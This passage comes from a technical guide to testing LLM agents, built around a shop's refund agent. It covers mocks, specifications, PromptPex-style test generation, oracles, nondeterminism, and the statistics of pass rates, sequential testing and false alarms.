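Chawla and Koul showed that the changes a test catches depend on which parts of the system run live. Their software replays some steps of a recorded run and executes the others with new code. They took six recorded incidents, including the refund based on an order number, and added a safeguard to the tool involved in each. They then made 192 small changes to the safeguarded tools to see whether tests would detect them. When every reply came from the recording, the tests caught none of the changes because the tools' code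 never ran. When the tool ran live, the tests caught 51.

Most of the remaining changes made no difference to the recorded case. A recording of a $230 refund, for example, can't reveal that someone has changed the limit from $200 to $220. The shop would also need cases just below and just above the limit. The incidents were small and used a simulated model, so the experiment tested the tools' code and not the prompts.

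Heavy use of mocks may become more common as AI writes more tests. Hora and Robbes found in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) that coding agents added mocks in 36% of their changes involving tests, compared with 26% for other contributors. The study looked at software in general, and the higher rate doesn't prove that the extra mocks were unnecessary. But a developer who asks a coding agent to "add tests for the refund agent" should check whether any of the new tests call the real model.

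### The test pyramid

Software teams often arrange their tests as a pyramid, with many quick unit tests at the bottom, fewer integration tests in the middle and a few end-to-end tests at the top. Kohl and colleagues apply this to agents, using a build system that runs the bottom layer first and moves up a layer only if all the tests pass. In a multi-agent system, they treat each agent as a component and test the connections between agents in the middle layer.

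Companies differ on how much to mock. Block mocks the model in the bottom layer of tests, so an inconsistent result there must come from the software, not the AI. Pydantic's *Testing and Evals* describes a setting that blocks accidental calls to real models during such tests. AWS advises mocking dependencies in unit tests but using real services in a separate test environment for integration tests.

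The pyramid fits agents imperfectly because prompt tests are slow and cost money, which puts them towards the top of the pyramid. Red Hat runs unit tests on every proposed code change but runs tests with a real model only at night. If someone at the shop edits the refund agent's prompt in the morning, every test that runs before that night could pass without testing the edit. An edit to a prompt should therefore trigger that prompt's tests immediately, or at least before release.

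### How isolation misleads

Mocks go out of date. If the order checker changes from reporting one total to reporting the price of the goods and the delivery fee separately, but its mock still returns a single total, the refund agent will pass its tests and may then refund the wrong amount in production. Chawla and Koul's tool catches some outdated recordings by stopping with an error if a new version calls a replayed component more or fewer times than before. But it matches replies by their position in the sequence, not their content, so if the refund agent looks up the wrong order, it will still receive the recorded details of the right one.

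Xiong and colleagues found that the best-tested of their ten systems, the coding agent Kimi Code, had shared helper functions that built mocked replies in the correct format. Its tests detected 71% of the introduced faults. The tests for OpenClaw, whose developers had built their mocks more haphazardly, detected 53%. Two projects aren't enough to establish the cause of the difference, but shared helpers do let a developer update the format in one place. The shop could also check its mocks against real replies from the order checker every week.

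Test inputs may also be cleaner than real ones. A developer who writes a mock order will probably include every field, whereas a real order may have a missing price or two partial deliveries. Nobody seems to have measured this difference directly, but results from Xiong and colleagues hint at it. They sampled 700 points where the code's next step depends on the model's output or something derived from it. Existing tests covered all the outcomes at 38% of the points that handle tool requests, which have a fixed format, but at only 18% of those that handle recovery from errors.

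Even recordings can be too clean. Teams often remove personal data before saving them, and if the refund agent's recording uses the same placeholder for the customer's email address and the address on the order, the two will match even when the originals differed. The shop should keep some recordings of failed and confusing conversations, replace personal data with distinct made-up values, and delete fields from a few cases.

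Short tests leave out the conversation's history. In live use, a customer may ask for a refund after ten messages about a different order, for which they have already proved their identity. The refund agent might wrongly assume that this check also covers the order being refunded, and a test that begins with the refund request would miss the error. Kohl and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents performed worse as conversations grew longer.

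Scripting the earlier messages, as in the winter-tyre test, solves part of this problem. But if the messages come from an old recording, the agent's replies reflect the old prompt. With the new prompt, the agent might have asked for the order number at the start and avoided the situation the test puts it in. The shop therefore also needs some tests in which the real model conducts the whole conversation, with only the tools and the other agents mocked.

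## Turning an agent's instructions into conformance tests

A tester can't yet check the refund agent's three rules. "Verify the customer's identity" leaves open what the agent should do if the check fails, and "above $200" leaves open whether the delivery fee counts. Before writing tests, the shop has to turn the prompt into a specification, a list of what the agent must, may and must not do.

### Writing the specification

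Collecting requirements starts with the prompt, but the prompt omits much of what people expect. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gathered requirements for three writing tasks from existing prompts, from a language model's suggestions of what could go wrong, and from mistakes in real outputs. The shop has better material in its bug tracker, its support queue and the checks its developers already do by hand, all of which Anthropic recommends going through.

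Yang and colleagues then left some requirements out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the missing requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in certain situations, as most of the refund agent's rules do. Compliance with unstated requirements was also almost twice as likely to drop sharply when the model changed. After one update, GPT-4o's answers were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. An agent can therefore meet an unwritten requirement for months and then stop meeting it when the model changes.

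Putting every requirement in the prompt can make a model follow them less reliably. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o managed only 85.0% with 19 at once. Current models probably cope better with long lists. Still, the specification can be longer than the prompt, and the shop should test every requirement in it, including those the prompt omits.

The next step is to split the requirements into single rules. "Pass every refund above $200 to a person" contains two rules. The agent must not request the refund, and it must hand the case over to a person. An agent that crashed would obey the first and break the second, so each needs its own check.

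Each rule also needs a status, either mandatory or advisory. A rule is mandatory if breaking it should block a release, which is the main thing a tester needs to decide. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) uses four categories, labelling the parts of coding agents' prompts as mandates, prohibitions, guidance or information.

Mandatory rules can conflict. In the prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Mason found one instruction to always use a to-do-list tool and others to never use it while saving code changes. The model had to break one of them, with no error message. Mason judged that a simple program could have found 20 of the prompt's 21 problems by comparing labelled passages, though a person had to label them first.

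Some conflicts between rules don't show in their wording. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) describes two programming rules whose text didn't overlap, though one silently defeated the other. Models asked to compare the rules missed the conflict in all five attempts, but rerunning a recorded example exposed it.

When rules conflict, the usual remedy is to rank them. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) explicitly ranks a support agent's policies, with protection of personal data first and identity checks second. The shop needs a ranking too. Suppose its staff want the agent to turn away anyone who fails the identity check. If a customer fails it and asks for $230, one rule requires the agent to deny the request and another requires it to pass the request to a person. The shop ranks denial first.

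Vague words need examples, but an example helps only if the possible readings give different answers for it. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for 40 small programming tasks, each of which deliberately left one question open. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished the two readings. Mitsui proposes naming the open question, writing two throwaway programs that answer it differently, and keeping only an input on which their results differ. A person then chooses the right result. The method found such an input for 92.5% of the tasks.

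For the delivery fee, the shop can do this with arithmetic. An order with $230 of goods goes to a person under either reading. An order with $195 of goods and a $10 fee goes to a person only if the fee counts. The shop decides that it does, and ends up with this specification:

| | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | Check the customer's identity before requesting a refund or passing a case on | Mandatory |
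| B | Deny the request if the check fails | Mandatory; outranks D |
| C | Never request a refund above $200, including delivery | Mandatory |
| D | Pass every such case to a person | Mandatory |
| E | Return only a JSON record with the four agreed fields | Mandatory |
| F | Record "refunded" only after the refund tool reports success | Mandatory |
| G | Copy no internal notes into the record | Mandatory |
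| H | Give the reason in one sentence | Advisory |

Rules F, G and H came from the shop's staff and appear nowhere in the prompt.

### Generating tests with PromptPex

PromptPex automates much of this work for prompts that take one input and return one output. In the 2026 version, GPT-5 carries out the first four steps and o4-mini does the grading.

1. Describe the valid inputs. For the prompt that asks for a word's part-of-speech tag, the tool wrote that the input is a sentence and a single word from it. The prompt leaves open whether "ice cream" would count, so the description shows its author a gap.
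2. List the output rules. Each rule must be checkable without the others and must hold for any input. "Return only the tag" qualifies, but "tag 'quick' as an adjective" does not.
3. Invert each rule. The opposite of "return only the tag" is "return the tag together with its full name".
4. Generate inputs from the rules and their opposites. The opposites steer the generator towards inputs that tempt a model into a breach, such as the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb and might draw out two tags. Each input must still fit the description from step 1, and the tool records which rule it came from.
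5. Run the prompt on these inputs and grade compliance. A judge model receives the prompt and the output, but not the input, and decides whether the output obeys the prompt.

The developer can correct the input description and the rules before the tool generates any tests.

Sharma and colleagues tried this on 22 public prompts with four models: gpt-oss and smaller versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. For comparison, they had GPT-5 write tests from a single, carefully revised request for varied, difficult and valid ones. PromptPex's tests produced more non-compliant outputs than GPT-5's on all four models, and the difference was especially clear on gpt-oss, the strongest model. Tests based on inverted rules caused more failures than tests based on the original rules.

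The number of failures is an imperfect measure of test quality, because a judge's false alarm counts as much as a real breach. The same judge scored both sets of tests, which makes the comparison fairer. But each test ran only once per model, so chance could explain some of the failures.

On average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. Most of the others filled gaps in it. For a prompt that sorts news articles into categories, for example, the tool added a rule against explaining the choice of category. That is a sensible guess, but the prompt's author should decide whether to keep the rule.

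To check whether the tool had missed any rules, Sharma and colleagues built a second version of each prompt from a description of its task and the extracted rules. They then compared how often the two versions failed the baseline's tests. Agreement was 96.8%, or 99.9% without one outlier, a prompt about Shakespeare. This measure is generous because it compares failure rates rather than individual answers, and it uses cosine similarity, which ignores differences of scale. Two versions would score 100% even if one failed exactly twice as often as the other everywhere.

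The more serious limit is that PromptPex checks compliance with the prompt, not correctness. A model that tags "quick" as a noun passes, because "noun" is on the list of allowed tags. For the refund agent, the judge could object to a record that combines "refunded" with $230, since both facts are in the output. It could not detect a $40 refund on a $30 order, or a skipped identity check, which is visible only in the trace. (AgentPex, which Sharma and colleagues built for traces, covers procedure, and Microsoft describes it as able to invert rules too.)

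A wrong prompt, such as the one with the mistyped $2,000 limit, therefore produces wrong tests. The shop should compare the extracted rules with its own specification before it uses any of the tests. It would easily notice a $2,000 limit in the rules and a $200 limit in the specification. For a team that already has a specification, this comparison may be more useful than the tests.

### Kinds of test

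Testers who write tests by hand can borrow three types of test from CheckList, a method that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced for older language software. Many of the paper's examples test programs that label a text as positive, negative or neutral.

- A minimum functionality test pairs a simple input with a known answer. "I despised that aircraft" should come out negative.
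- An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks that the answer stays the same. One commercial program failed 20.8% of the time when only a place name changed.
- A directional test changes something relevant and checks that the answer moves the right way. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its label more positive, but with additions of this kind the same program failed 34.6% of the time.

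The failure rates are out of date, but the test types still work. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners given the method wrote twice as many tests as a group without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Rehan applies these test types to agents by writing one functionality test for each branch of the agent's decisions and building variants from that test. For the refund agent, the functionality test might involve a verified customer requesting a refund for a broken $40 kettle. Rewording the request gives an invariance test. Changing only the result of the identity check gives a directional test, because the agent should now deny the refund.

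Invariance and directional tests belong to a larger family, metamorphic tests, which check a relation between the outputs of two or more runs. They are useful when nobody knows the right answer to either run. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, define them as follows. Let f(x) be the system's output for input x. For two inputs, a metamorphic relation is a condition

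R(x₁, x₂, f(x₁), f(x₂))

that every correct system satisfies. The tester chooses x₁, transforms it into x₂, runs both and checks R.

Suppose a customer used a discount code on five items and returns two of them. The tester may not know exactly how much the shop owes, but the amount shouldn't depend on which of the two items the customer mentions first. Returning a third item shouldn't reduce the refund either. It is better to compare what the agent did in each run than how it worded the result. Zheng and colleagues describe a benchmark that treats two runs as equivalent if they leave the same end state.

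Metamorphic tests can't detect an agent that is consistently wrong. If the refund agent always ignores the discount, reordering the items will not reveal it. A violation also shows only that at least one of the outputs is wrong, not which one. And the transformation has to preserve what the tester thinks it preserves. Changing "I'd like my money back" to "I'd like to send this back" could turn a refund request into an exchange request. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which many published code transformations that were supposed to be harmless changed what the code did.

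### Choosing an oracle

The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct. Huo and colleagues consider it especially acute for agents. No oracle works well for all rules, and those that take few resources to run fail differently from those that take many.

| Oracle | Cost of each check | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check: does the record have the right fields and types? | Almost nothing | Accepts a well-formed record with the wrong amount |
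| Tool-call order: did one call come before another? | Almost nothing | Rejects a valid route that the tester didn't foresee |
| Planted marker: does a made-up value appear in the output? | Almost nothing | Misses a leak in different words |
| End-state check: what did the agent change? | Low | Accepts a good result from a forbidden procedure |
| Metamorphic relation: do related runs agree? | At least two runs | Accepts consistent mistakes |
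| Judge model: does the text meet a written criterion? | One or more model calls | Misreads some outputs, and may change its verdict |
| Person | Minutes of staff time | Tires, and may disagree with colleagues |

Rule E concerns only the form of the record, so a schema check is enough. For rule A, it is enough to check the order of tool calls. Planted markers suit rule G. Rehan puts an invented Social Security number in the mocked data. If the number turns up in a reply, the agent must have copied it, so false alarms are very unlikely.

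End-state checks are enough when only the result matters. With a mocked refund tool, the end state is the list of refunds the agent requested. Some rules need two oracles. hamel.dev's *AI Evals* gives the example of an agent that must wait for a cancellation to succeed before telling the customer about it. A test for this rule has to check both the tool's reply and the agent's message. Rule F is the same kind of rule.

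Code can check little about open-ended output. Sharma and colleagues tried to do without a judge by converting their extracted rules into programs and generating up to 100 random inputs for each prompt. For a request such as rewriting a paragraph more clearly, the programs could check little more than whether the output kept the names and added no new numbers. The random inputs also tended to be ordinary.

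Testing the reply writer therefore requires a judge model for questions such as whether a message promises a refund that the refund agent denied. Anthropic advises using code where possible and judges where necessary. It suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and allowing it to answer "Unknown". The shop has to measure how often each judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with people's. Paying people to grade every run is too expensive, but only people can settle what the specification should contain.

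### Eight tests for the refund agent

These tests use the real model and prompt with mocked tools. Except where the table differs, the customer writes "My kettle arrived broken. Please refund order 1047", the order has no delivery fee, the identity check confirms the customer, and the refund tool accepts any amount and reports success. Every test also requires a valid record, so an agent that crashes can't pass.

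| | Customer's message | Mocked replies | Assertion | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | Order total $199.99 | Identity check, then exactly one refund request, for $199.99; decision is "refunded" | A |
| 2 | Standard | Order total $200.00 | As in test 1, for $200.00 | A |
| 3 | Standard | Order total $200.01 | Identity check, then one handover to a person; no refund request | A, C, D |
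| 4 | Standard | Order total $230; identity check fails | No refund request and no handover; decision is "denied" | B |
| 5 | Standard | Order total $40; refund tool returns an error every time | Decision is not "refunded" | F |
| 6 | Standard, plus "Explain your decision step by step" | Order total $40 | The whole output is one JSON record with exactly four fields | E |
| 7 | Standard | Order total $40; order contains the internal note "QX-7714" | "QX-7714" appears nowhere in the record | G |
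| 8 | One polite and one angry version | Order total $40 in both runs | Both runs request the same refund and reach the same decision | A–D |

Test 2 catches an agent that has confused "above $200" with "$200 or more". If test 2 fails but test 1 passes, the agent has probably made this mistake. If both fail, something else is wrong. Tests 2 and 3 also form a directional pair, since a one-cent difference should change the outcome.

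Test 4 checks the ranking of rules B and D. Test 6 applies PromptPex's method of inverting rules to rule E. The customer asks for an explanation, which gives the agent a reason to add text outside the record. An agent that denied both requests would pass test 8, so that test is useful only alongside tests that require a refund.

The last column follows Rehan's principle that every test should check behaviour required by a clause in the specification. It also shows that no test yet covers the order with $195 of goods and a $10 delivery fee, and that none checks rule H. Each test also needs more than one run.

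### Tone and other requirements that resist rules

The reply writer's requirement to be warm and professional is harder to test. Rehan concedes that properties like "be empathetic" are hard to specify precisely. Anthropic's sample refund test uses a judge model to decide whether the agent "showed empathy for customer's frustration".

The shop can first separate the parts that are easy to check. The reply should name the faulty item, give the correct refund amount and not blame the customer. A cold reply could still meet all three, so a judge or a person has to assess the rest.

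Anthropic's test for whether a criterion is ready is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict. The shop could give two of its support staff the same 20 replies. If they often disagree about which are warm enough, the criterion needs more examples. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that when an automated grader's verdicts are unstable, the requirement itself may be ambiguous. Tone should probably stay advisory until people agree, but the shop can forbid insults outright.

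### Tests that are too strict

Testers who worry about missing faults can easily write tests that reject acceptable behaviour. Anthropic found that requiring an exact sequence of tool calls made tests brittle, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the testers hadn't foreseen. Anthropic generally prefers to grade what the agent produced.

That advice goes too far for the refund agent, because skipping the identity check is a failure even when the customer is genuine. But a test should enforce a sequence of steps only where a rule requires it. Test 1 requires the identity check to come before the refund, but lets the agent look up the customer's order before or after the check. Test 5 lets the agent either retry the refund or pass the case to a person, because the specification doesn't require one over the other.

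Exact matching causes similar trouble. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults, and gave the model less restrictive surrounding code, it scored 95%. The refund tests should treat 200 and 200.00 as the same amount, but they should not allow a margin of error, because a margin of one cent would defeat test 3.

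A set of tests can also be too strict as a whole if it checks only one side of a behavior. Anthropic warns that testing only whether an agent searches the web when it should can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. If the shop tested only forbidden refunds, a prompt that sent every case to a person could pass. Tests 1 and 2 rule that out by requiring the agent to pay a refund.

An over-strict test can block a good version or lead developers to change a sound prompt just to pass it. When a test fails, someone should read the trace before editing the prompt. If the agent broke no rule, the test needs correcting, and if the staff still dislike what the agent did, the specification is missing a rule.

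## Deciding pass or fail when outputs vary

Suppose the shop runs test 3, where the order costs $200.01, and the refund agent correctly hands the case to a person. That single pass hardly distinguishes an agent that always handles this case correctly from one that gets it wrong one time in five, because the second agent would still pass 80% of the time. A single failure shows that the agent can break the rule, but not how often it does.

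### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output the same every time for the same input, but hosted models often still give different outputs.

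*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

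The lab gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A company that runs its own model can accept that slowdown, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't apply the fix. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature.

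Small differences matter more for agents, because an early choice of words can lead to a different tool call. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two temperature-zero runs in which the same agent tried to fix the same bug. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

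Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two agent programs on the same 500 SWE-bench tasks, ten times at each of two temperature settings. Scores from single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reliably narrow the range. The models were open and solved about 16% to 64% of the tasks, and scores have less room to vary when an agent passes nearly every task.

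Temperature zero can also make a test misleading. It lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a test at that setting would not have shown how the agent performed in use. *GYROval* (2026) cites Evan Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can bias a measurement. Suppose the refund agent responds to a certain message by starting with the identity check 70% of the time and going straight to the refund otherwise. At temperature zero it might pass every test, but in production it would skip the check for 30% of the customers who write that message. The shop should test with its production settings.

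### A test as a claim about the pass rate

Since the results vary, a test has to check a claim about how often the agent succeeds, such as "the agent handles this case correctly in at least 90% of runs". *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a method and software tool for regression testing, bases all its tests on claims of this form.

A simple way to check the claim is to run the test ten times and require at least nine passes. For an agent with a true pass rate of 80%, the chance of meeting that requirement is

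10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.376

or about 38%.

| True pass rate | Chance of at least 9 passes in 10 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 91% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 70% | 15% |

This rule would block an agent that meets the 90% target about a quarter of the time, and would release an agent that succeeds only 80% of the time in more than a third of cases. Allowing up to three attempts at the test raises the 80% agent's chance of passing to 76%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results.

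Ten runs are often too few for a yes or no, so Bhardwaj adds a third verdict. AgentAssay first calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of pass rates produced by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. It then compares the interval with the threshold:

- **Pass:** the whole interval is at or above the threshold.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is below the threshold.
- **Inconclusive:** the threshold lies inside the interval.

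AgentAssay uses the Wilson interval. If a share p of n runs passed, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler formula in many textbooks breaks down when every run passes. After 10 passes out of 10, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

With a threshold of 85%, the verdicts look like this:

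| Result | Wilson interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 56.2% to 80.9% | Fail |
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The agent passed 90% of its runs in each of the last three rows, but only the row with 200 runs has enough data to show that the agent meets the threshold.

AgentAssay's gate sends inconclusive results to a person instead of blocking the release, which is reasonable for an advisory rule. For the identity check, the shop should do more runs before asking a person, because a reviewer who sees 45 passes out of 50 has no better way than the formula to tell whether the true rate is 80% or 95%.

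An inconclusive test also differs from one that didn't run properly. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests models that predict how an environment will behave, reports the two separately. If the shop's test machine loses its network connection, the run provides no evidence about the agent, so the shop should repeat it. A run in which the agent itself crashes counts as a failure.

### Rules that the agent should never break

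The shop would like the refund agent to check identity in 100% of cases, but no number of runs can prove that it does. The shop can only put a limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 clean runs, f is about 5.8%. Bringing it below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and a plan that allows one failure takes 473. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer. (This bound guards against error in one direction only, so it is slightly tighter than the Wilson interval, which would allow a failure rate of up to 7.1% after 50 clean runs.)

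Practitioners are often told to build a suite of 10 to 50 varied cases, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). Such a suite helps find common kinds of failure, but an agent that passed all 50 cases once could still be skipping the identity check for one customer in 17.

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If 2,000 customers a month ask for refunds above the limit, that rate means 20 wrong decisions a month. The $200 limit in the refund tool's code is meant to stop such payments.

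### How many runs a regression test needs

A regression test can go wrong by blocking a version that is no worse than the accepted one (a false alarm) or by releasing a version that is worse (a miss). Suppose the accepted refund agent passes a test 90% of the time. The shop wants to catch a drop to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss.

If the shop already knows the 90% figure precisely, the new version needs about 100 runs:

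n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 101

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution, the bell curve, and cut off its top 5% and 10%. If the shop has to estimate both pass rates, each version needs about 214 runs:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214

The second figure is larger because chance now affects the baseline too. The shop can reduce the work by keeping the accepted version's results and adding to them over time, so only the new version needs a full set of runs. But if the provider has changed the model since those results were collected, they no longer describe the accepted version. Rerunning a sample of the old tests would help reveal this.

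Smaller drops take many more runs to detect. With the same error rates, catching a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 745 runs per version. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on a benchmark of 500 tasks, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine complete runs of each agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36, even with a 20% chance of missing the improvement. The shop's private benchmark also has 500 tasks, so the shop shouldn't act on a one-point change after a single run.

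For routine checks, Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 runs per test and considers this enough to detect drops of 15 points or more. That seems optimistic. If the baseline pass rate is known to be 90%, a 30-run test must allow six failures to keep false alarms below 5%. It would then catch a drop to 75% about 65% of the time and a drop to 80% about 39% of the time.

To report a regression, AgentAssay also requires the observed drop to be at least as large as the smallest drop the team wants to detect, so that it ignores differences too small to matter. But if the true drop is exactly ten points, the observed drop will be smaller than ten about half the time, so a ten-point minimum would miss about half of these regressions instead of 10%. With 214 runs per version, a five-point minimum would avoid this problem.

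### Stopping early

If the first ten of 100 runs all fail, running the other 90 wastes money. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which AgentAssay uses, lets a tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester keeps a running total that measures how much better the results fit a pass rate of 80% than one of 90%.

A failure has a probability of 0.2 if the agent has regressed and 0.1 if it hasn't. A pass has a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. The tester adds the logarithm of the ratio after each run:

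- a failure adds ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.693;
- a pass adds ln(0.8 / 0.9) = −0.118.

The error rates that the shop chose determine where to stop:

- at ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89 or above, the version fails;
- at ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25 or below, it passes.

The upper limit is the natural log of the ratio between how often a regressed agent should fail the test and how often a sound one should. Those rates are 90% and 5%, so the ratio is 18 and the limit is ln(18), or 2.89. The lower limit is calculated the same way from the rates at which the two agents should pass, 10% and 95%.

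The test ends after 20 straight passes, which bring the total to −2.36, or after 5 straight failures, which bring it to 3.47. Each failure cancels about six passes, so an agent that fails once needs 25 passes instead of 20.

The test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true pass rate is 90% or 80%. The AgentAssay paper gives 52 and 34 for this example, but its formulas give about 54 for both. If the true rate is near 85%, the average rises to about 80 runs because the results fit 80% and 90% about equally well. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation more efficient, also finds that the savings from early stopping depend on how difficult the decision is.

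A pass here is weaker evidence than a pass by the Wilson interval. After 20 straight passes, that interval runs from 84% to 100%, so the shop has good evidence that the pass rate hasn't fallen to 80% but hasn't shown that it is at least 90%.

Early stopping also requires a rule designed for repeated checking. A tester who applies an ordinary significance test after every run, and stops at the first alarm, risks a false alarm each time. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect on two sets of evaluation data in which nothing had changed. Each check had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but repeated checking eventually raised an alarm in 75% of trials on one set and 67% on the other.

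Wald's test needs a specific alternative, such as 80%, but more recent "anytime-valid" methods can work without one. As *CELEUS* (2026) explains, these methods keep a measure of evidence that, if nothing is wrong, has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester stops when the measure reaches 20. *PACE* (2026) applied such a rule to agents that repeatedly revise themselves. Accepting every apparent improvement was wrong 33% to 53% of the time, while the anytime-valid rule accepted the one real improvement and no false ones.

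All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same throughout. Bhardwaj warns that some providers cache replies to identical requests, so 20 passes might be one pass repeated 20 times. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that testers should put cases in random order. If the easy ones come first, the test may stop before it reaches the hard ones.

### AgentAssay's savings and fingerprints

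Bhardwaj tried AgentAssay on shopping, customer-support and programming tasks with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiments took 7,605 trials and cost $227, about three cents per trial. The paper reports that sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 78% and that a "behavioural fingerprint" had 86% detection power, compared with 0% for pass/fail testing, but both results need qualification.

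The 78% reduction is from a fixed 100 runs to 22. The sequential test stopped at 22 runs every time because the agents passed every run, which is the best case for a sound agent. With a true pass rate of 90%, the shop's test would take 54 runs on average, a reduction of nearly half.

A fingerprint summarises a trace in 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how much it wrote and what the run cost. AgentAssay uses Hotelling's T² test, which checks several averages at once, to compare the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. A change that doesn't affect the pass rate can still alter these numbers.

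But the experiment contained no drop in the pass rate, so pass/fail testing had nothing to detect and 0% was the correct result. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the pass rate never moved, and says that experiments with deliberate regressions are still in preparation. Until then, the 86% shows how often the fingerprints differed, not how often they revealed a worse agent. Some of the differences could be false alarms. (The paper also gives the figure as 79% in places.)

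A fingerprint can even change because the agent has improved, for example when the refund agent stops looking up every order twice. Missing a fault is more dangerous. The fingerprint counts tool calls but ignores their order, so an agent that pays before checking identity would look almost the same as one that follows the rule. An agent that refunds the wrong amount could look the same too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring the frequency of actions and their order separately.

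Fingerprints are still useful as a warning, especially after an unannounced model update, when the pass rate may look normal. After a warning, someone should read a few of the traces, but the warning alone should not block a release.

AgentAssay reports a 100% saving when it analyses stored traces and runs nothing new. This works well for some questions. If the shop adds a rule about delivery fees, it can search last month's traces to see how often the current agent would have broken it. But stored traces, like recorded replies, can't test a new prompt. Bhardwaj acknowledges this in a theorem stating that a regression test can reuse the old version's traces but needs fresh runs of the new version. The 100% saving therefore doesn't apply when the shop edits its refund agent.

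### False alarms across many tests

Even a 5% false-alarm rate per test adds up across the shop's eight tests. If the refund agent hasn't changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 50 tests, it is 92%. Developers who see false alarms at almost every release will soon ignore all alarms.

AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The correction uses each regression test's p-value, which is the probability of results at least this bad if the agent had not got worse. The tester sorts the eight p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/8 (0.00625), the next with 0.05/7 (0.00714), and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit and counts only the tests before it as regressions. If the two smallest are 0.004 and 0.02, the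 shop has found one regression.

The correction makes real regressions harder to detect. To catch a drop from a known 90% to 80% at the strictest of these limits, a test needs about 160 runs instead of 100.

Another option is to repeat any failed test with fresh runs and block the release only if it fails again. This cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% per test, or about 2% across all eight. The chance of missing a real regression rises from 10% to 19%, because the test now has to detect it twice. The shop should choose the procedure before it sees any results, or a developer under pressure will be tempted to repeat only the tests whose failures are inconvenient.

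The right balance depends on how much harm a missed regression would do. Rule H asks for a one-sentence reason, and missing a regression there does little harm, so the shop can correct strictly. A missed regression in the identity check could let an impostor get paid, so the shop might skip the correction for that test and accept occasional false alarms.

When the gate requires a pass verdict on every test, none of this is necessary to protect against releasing a bad agent. An agent that skips identity checks still has to pass the identity-check test, however many other tests the team adds. Extra tests only make the gate more likely to hold back a good version.

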